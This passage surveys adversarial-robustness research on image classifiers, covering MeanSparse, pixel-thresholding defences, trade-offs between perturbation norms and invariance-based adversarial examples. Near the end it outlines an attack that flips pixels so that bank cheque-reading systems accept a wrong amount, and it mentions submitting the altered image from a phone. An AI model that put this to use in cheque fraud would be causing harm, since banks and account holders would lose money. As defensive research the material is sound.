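The learned features did no better than well-placed pixel thresholds. On MNIST, their 70.8% was slightly below the 74.6% that Eykholt and colleagues measured for plain binarization under an attack of the same length. On Fashion-MNIST, Chen and colleagues reached 51.5% with two fitted codewords, though their attack had no restarts. The learned features probably had no advantage because most of the filters had come to resemble single pixels during training, which made the method largely equivalent to pixel thresholding.

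Bakiskan and colleagues left CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as open problems. Natural photographs contain edges of every strength, so the outputs of a filter like the one above are probably spread across the range between clusters as evenly as the pixel values are.

Later work has mostly added thresholds to networks that are already robust. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022), for example, describes rounding the features after a single block of layers in adversarially trained networks. The most successful version is *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024).

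MeanSparse works on the signals just before each activation function, the non-linear step between layers. One pass over the training images gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel. The method then replaces each value a as follows:

- If |a − μ| ≤ ασ, the output is μ.
- Otherwise, the output is a, unchanged.

The developer chooses a single α for the whole network. Amini and colleagues argue that values near the mean, which are the most common, are also the least informative, so flattening them hinders the attacker more than the classifier. Unlike pixel rounding, this places the flat region where values are most concentrated. Perturbations to larger values still pass through in full.

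The width of the flat region, set by α, affects both robustness and clean accuracy. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse with α = 0.25 raised accuracy under a strong form of PGD from 73.87% to 74.74% and hardly changed clean accuracy. With α = 0.5, accuracy under the same attack was 72.37%, lower than without MeanSparse, and clean accuracy dropped by almost a point.

MeanSparse is supported by better evidence than the early pixel defences were. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients, so gradient attacks alone cannot establish that it improves robustness, but they also found an improvement under black-box attacks. An adaptive attack that used the locations, means and variances of the flat regions lowered accuracy slightly, but accuracy stayed substantially above the original network's.

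The gain is nevertheless small, and it depends on adversarial training, since MeanSparse did not make ordinarily trained networks more robust. It added 1.6 points on the best CIFAR-10 network, about the same as the gain Chen and colleagues measured when they rounded the input pixels to a much weaker adversarially trained network, though Amini and colleagues tested MeanSparse much more thoroughly.

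### Robustness on CIFAR-10 today

Amini and colleagues reached the highest accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 75.28%, by adding MeanSparse to an adversarially trained network from Bartoldson and colleagues that scored 73.71% without it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists the original network as first on the public leaderboard RobustBench. For readers who distrust any defence that masks gradients, 73.71% is the more cautious figure.

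Most of the progress since Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% has come from larger networks and more training images, including synthetic ones. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues is 94 layers deep and 16 times as wide as the standard design. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarizes experiments in which robustness increased with both network size and the amount of synthetic data, though poor synthetic images limited the benefit of scale.

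Even with more training data, networks still classify attacked training images more accurately than attacked test images. Before Amini and colleagues modified the network they used to compare values of α, it correctly classified 93.4% of attacked training images but only 73.9% of attacked test images. The scaling experiments also suggest that accuracy is limited to about 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too.

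## Perturbations that thresholding does not stop

Even on digits, a cut-off at 0.5 protects a classifier only if the attacker is limited to moderate changes to each pixel. An attacker who can change a few pixels a lot gets past it easily. A thresholded model can also wrongly keep its prediction after a change that makes people read a different digit.

### What it costs to flip a pixel

An attacker has to raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.5 to flip it. An ℓ∞ bound below 0.5 prevents this, but bounds in the other norms let the attacker concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels. Flipping k black pixels requires a perturbation of size 0.5√k in ℓ2, 0.5k in ℓ1 and k in ℓ0. Grey pixels on the edges of strokes need a smaller change, only 0.1 for a pixel at 0.4, so flipping them takes a smaller perturbation in every norm except ℓ0.

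| Budget | Black pixels the attacker can flip | Pixels at 0.4 the attacker can flip |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | none | all |
| ℓ∞, 0.5 | all | all |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 9 | 225 |
| ℓ1, 10 | 20 | 100 |
| ℓ0, 12 | 12 | 12 |

With an ℓ∞ budget just above 0.5, the attacker can flip white pixels too.

Thresholding can help the attacker by increasing the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation. Raising 25 pixels from 0.4 to 0.5 is a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. After thresholding, each of those pixels has changed by 1, so the norm is 5.

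Thresholding does not stop an attacker from moving the digit. If a black-and-white digit is shifted by one pixel, thresholding leaves the shifted image unchanged. Tramèr and Boneh attacked MNIST networks with shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. Their ℓ∞-trained network, which had learned its own thresholds, classified only 0.2% of images correctly when the attacker could choose between these movements and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.3. A network trained against both kinds of attack classified 83.8% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker combined a smaller movement with a smaller ℓ∞ perturbation.

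### Six models under three norms

The broadest test of binarization across norms is in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, by Schott, Rauber and colleagues. They compared six models:

- an ordinary convolutional network
- a network of the same design, trained and tested on binarized images
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares the input with the training images
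- the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues
- a new model called analysis by synthesis (ABS)
- Binary ABS, which thresholds the input of the ABS model at 0.5

ABS has a separate generator for each of the ten digits, trained only on images of that digit. To classify an input, it searches each generator for the image that best matches the input, with a penalty for unusual images, and picks the digit with the best score. The method is slow because the search starts from 8,000 random points per class. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 reached only 54% clean accuracy.

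Schott and colleagues used gradient attacks, transfer attacks, decision-based attacks and an attack designed for ABS. For the binarized models, they estimated gradients both with the straight-through method and numerically. They then trimmed each successful perturbation by setting every changed pixel either back to its original value or to 0.5. This makes the perturbation smaller without changing the model's answer.

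The table shows accuracy under the most effective of these attacks for each image. The figure in brackets is the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, which is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%.

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
| Binarized network | 98.5% | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
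| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% (0.19) | 53% (1.5) | 34% (10) |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22) |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36) |

Binarization raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64% under ℓ∞ attacks but lowered it from 8% to 3% under ℓ2 attacks. The two networks have different weights, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. The two ABS models make a cleaner comparison because they use the same generators and differ only in the threshold and a small adjustment of the class scores. In these models, binarization raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 8% to 77% and cut ℓ2 accuracy from 80% to 39%.

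Grey pixels probably account for the loss under ℓ2, because they need a smaller change than black pixels to cross the threshold. The binarized network's median ℓ2 perturbation of 0.9 is large enough to flip only three black pixels, yet attacks that minimized the number of changed pixels had to change a median of 11. Flipping 11 black pixels would take an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.66. The ℓ2 attacks must therefore have flipped grey pixels, which are at the edges of the strokes.

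The results also depended heavily on the choice of attack. Under ℓ2, the decision-based Boundary Attack left 84% of images correctly classified by the binarized network, while the gradient-based DeepFool attack left 11%. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 37% with the Boundary Attack and 91% with DeepFool. Mądry and colleagues had earlier reported that their network was still quite accurate at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, but they had used only PGD, which gradient masking makes unreliable in this norm.

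### Adversarial training compared with a plain cut-off

Schott and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on MNIST performs not much better than simple binarization. Both networks fell to 50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.34, which supports this. At 0.3, however, the adversarially trained network misclassified 12% of images and the binarized one 36%.

Both comparisons are correct because the two accuracy curves have different shapes. As the perturbation size rose from 0.3 to 0.34, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 88% to 50%, while the binarized network's fell only from 64% to 50%. The steeper fall comes just beyond the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. Schott and colleagues point out that a test at 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS over the adversarially trained network. The results of Eykholt and colleagues show the same reversal with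 simpler models.

The median does not require choosing a budget, but it describes only one point on the curve. If a developer knows that an attacker cannot exceed 0.3, the 24-point difference at that budget is the relevant one. Otherwise, the advantage of adversarial training is much less certain.

The ℓ0 results are weaker, because training against a different norm made the network less robust to changes in a few pixels. Changing four pixels was enough to fool the adversarially trained network on half of the images, compared with nine pixels for the ordinary network.

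### Why protection in one norm can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a conflict is unavoidable in a simple model with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong value and d weak ones. The strong value equals the label with a fixed probability of at least ½, and otherwise its opposite. Each weak value is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, centred at η for class +1 and −η for class −1, where η is proportional to 1/√d.

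A classifier that uses only the strong value resembles a thresholded one. It withstands any ℓ∞ change below 1, but an ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget on that value and flip it. A classifier that adds up the weak values resists small ℓ1 changes but is vulnerable to small ℓ∞ changes. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the sum for class +1 averages 200. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can lower this average only to 198, while an ℓ∞ attacker who lowers every weak value by 0.04 brings it to −200.

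No cleverer combination of the two can escape. Consider these attacks:

1. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η takes an input of class +1 and lowers every weak value by 2η. The weak values now look like those of class −1, while the strong value still points to +1.
2. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 takes an input of class −1 and flips its strong value. The strong value now points to +1, while the weak values still look like those of class −1.

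The two altered inputs have the same distribution but different correct labels, so any classifier's error rates on them add up to at least 1. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so the average error over the two attacks is at least ½, which is no better than guessing.

MNIST is less extreme than this model. Maini and colleagues trained a network against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks at once. At every stage of the attack, they tried a step in each norm and kept the one that raised the loss most. The network classified 58.4% of test images correctly when the attacker could choose among budgets of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1, while their network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks scored 3.7%. Under ℓ∞ attacks alone, however, the network trained on all three norms scored 62.7%, compared with 90.3% for the ℓ∞-trained network.

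### Cheques and printed words

Text-recognition systems that binarize their scans remove the small changes in pixel values that ordinary attacks make. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces SCAR, an attack that flips pixels between black and white.

In its simplest form, the attack tries flipping each pixel, keeps the flip that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct answer, and repeats. It needs the model's confidence scores but no gradients. SCAR refines this by flipping only pixels on the border between black and white areas, where a change is hard to notice. To save queries, it first tries the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and any pixels that had a large effect in the previous round.

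The simple version fooled a network trained on binarized MNIST on 80% of the test images by flipping at most 7 of the 784 pixels, and SCAR did almost as well. The Pointwise Attack needed more flips. Schott and colleagues relied mainly on it for their ℓ0 results, so the ℓ0 accuracies in their comparison may be too high.

Printed text is also vulnerable. Balkanski and colleagues attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source optical character recognition (OCR) program, on 100 four-letter words it had read correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract returned a different English word. Flipping one pixel was enough for about half of the words.

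They also licensed cheque-reading software from suppliers to major US banks. These systems are harder to fool because one model reads the amount in figures and another reads it in words, and the system flags the cheque if the two disagree. The attacker has to make both models read the same wrong amount:

1. Attack each model separately to weaken its confidence in the true amount.
2. Choose the wrong amount that both models now consider most plausible.
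3. Attack each model again to push it towards that amount.

The attack worked on 19 of 111 cheques. In one, the system read a cheque for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both readings. In about three quarters of the successful attacks, both models were at least 50% confident in the wrong amount. Those attacks flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide, but needed more than 10,000 queries per cheque. An attacker would not have to print the altered cheque, since a phone can be made to send the bank an image file instead of a photo from its camera.

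A classifier with binary inputs is not necessarily fragile to pixel flips. Balkanski and colleagues prove that a linear classifier exists for which every class contains at least one image that withstands d/4 − ½√(2d·log m) flips, where d is the number of pixels and m the number of classes. For ten classes and images the size of MNIST digits, that is 165 flips. The proof uses random templates that are far apart, so it does not show that a classifier of real digits could do as well. Binary ABS is more relevant evidence. It kept 82% accuracy against 12-pixel changes, while the binarized network kept 38% with the same cut-off, so the difference came from the part of the model after the threshold.

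### When people read another digit

The guarantee for black-and-white images covers every ℓ∞ change below 0.5, so an attacker can stay within it while drawing new strokes on the black background at brightness 0.49 and fading the old strokes to 0.51. A person sees both sets of strokes as the same grey, but the classifier receives only the old ones after thresholding.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) show pairs of images that people read as different digits but that become identical when thresholded at 0.5. They call the altered image an invariance-based adversarial example because its correct label has changed but the model's answer has not. Standard robustness tests assume that the correct label stays the same, so they count the model's unchanged answer as a success.

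To find such images automatically, Jacobsen and colleagues searched the training images of other digits for a close match to a test digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. They then made the test digit as similar to the match as the perturbation budget allowed. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. A follow-up, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), added a larger budget and 50 test digits that one of the team had altered by hand.

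| Permitted change | People read another digit, automatic attack | People read another digit, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The first two automatic figures probably count every image for which a new digit got the most votes. In their text, Jacobsen and colleagues report 48% and 14% under a stricter rule that requires at least 70% of people to agree on the new digit.

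Tramèr and colleagues then tested models on the images that people had read differently. The next table shows how often each model gave the new label.

| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Network trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 56% | 0% | 16% |

Binary ABS is 60% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks at 0.4 by the usual measure, but it agreed with people on only 8% (3 of 37) of the images whose meaning had changed within that budget. Both this figure and the undefended network's 33% (7 of 21) are based on few images. The undefended network in the earlier study got none of the 0.3 images right, so the gap between defended and undefended models at that budget depends on which undefended network is used.

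Tramèr and colleagues explain the two errors as a trade-off. Each image has a smallest change that makes people see another digit. A model robust only to changes smaller than this can still be fooled by larger ones that leave the digit recognisable, while a model robust to larger changes must ignore some that alter the digit. A single perturbation budget could avoid both errors only if the distance measure between images matched human judgement. They prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

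Their experiments with adversarial training fit this account. As they raised the training budget from 0 to 0.4, the models agreed less with people on the altered images. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training improved agreement, but models trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

A provably robust network can still make this error. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for perturbations of up to 0.4. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the network's label would stay the same even when the changes made people see a different digit.

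Such a model can still score well on MNIST because the dataset contains few images that would reveal its weaknesses. MNIST's digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to recognise an 8 in MNIST and remains useful under ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. This count presumably has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but a thresholded classifier can compute it easily.

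Neither study tested people at budgets below 0.3. At 0.1, where enumeration certified 96% of test images, a new stroke would be very faint, and probably few people would read a different digit. But thresholding at 0.5 removes strokes at 0.49 whatever budget the developer has in mind.

### Judging a defence by the threat it was built for

Defenders of thresholding can reply that these attacks fall outside what the method claims to stop. Mądry and colleagues say that the first step towards any guarantee is to define exactly which attacks a model should resist. Critics partly accept this, and Tramèr and colleagues mark the results that fall outside a defence's own limits and ask readers not to treat them as attacks.

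An ℓ∞ limit can also describe a real constraint. Suppose a factory checks every sensor reading against a second instrument and rejects any reading that differs by more than a set tolerance. An attacker who controls the first set of sensors can alter every reading, but only within the tolerance. If each sensor reports one of two states, such as a valve being open or closed, a cut-off halfway between them stops the attack completely. There is no invariance problem either, because a slightly altered reading still has the same meaning.

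The reply is weaker for images. Mądry and colleagues chose their set of permitted changes to capture which images look alike, and left better measures of similarity to future research. Their ℓ∞ budget was a substitute for human perception rather than a description of what a real attacker can do. It therefore matters that the budget matches perception poorly. People read a different digit in about a fifth of the images altered automatically at 0.3, while changing four pixels can fool a network with 88% accuracy at that budget and leave the digit perfectly readable.

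Researchers disagree about what this means for MNIST as a benchmark. Jacobsen and colleagues consider it a poor choice for most work on adversarial examples because its pixels are almost binary and its classes are well separated. They used it because it was the only dataset on which others regarded ℓ∞ robustness as nearly solved. Schott and colleagues would count MNIST as solved only when a model has at least 99% clean accuracy and the images that fool it also look ambiguous to people.

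Tramèr and Boneh argue for keeping MNIST as a benchmark. In their view, the ease of defending it against ℓ∞ attacks becomes a disadvantage when a model must resist attacks in several norms, because the model learns thresholds that leave it vulnerable in the other norms. If researchers cannot solve that problem on such simple images, they have little reason to expect the same methods to work on harder ones.
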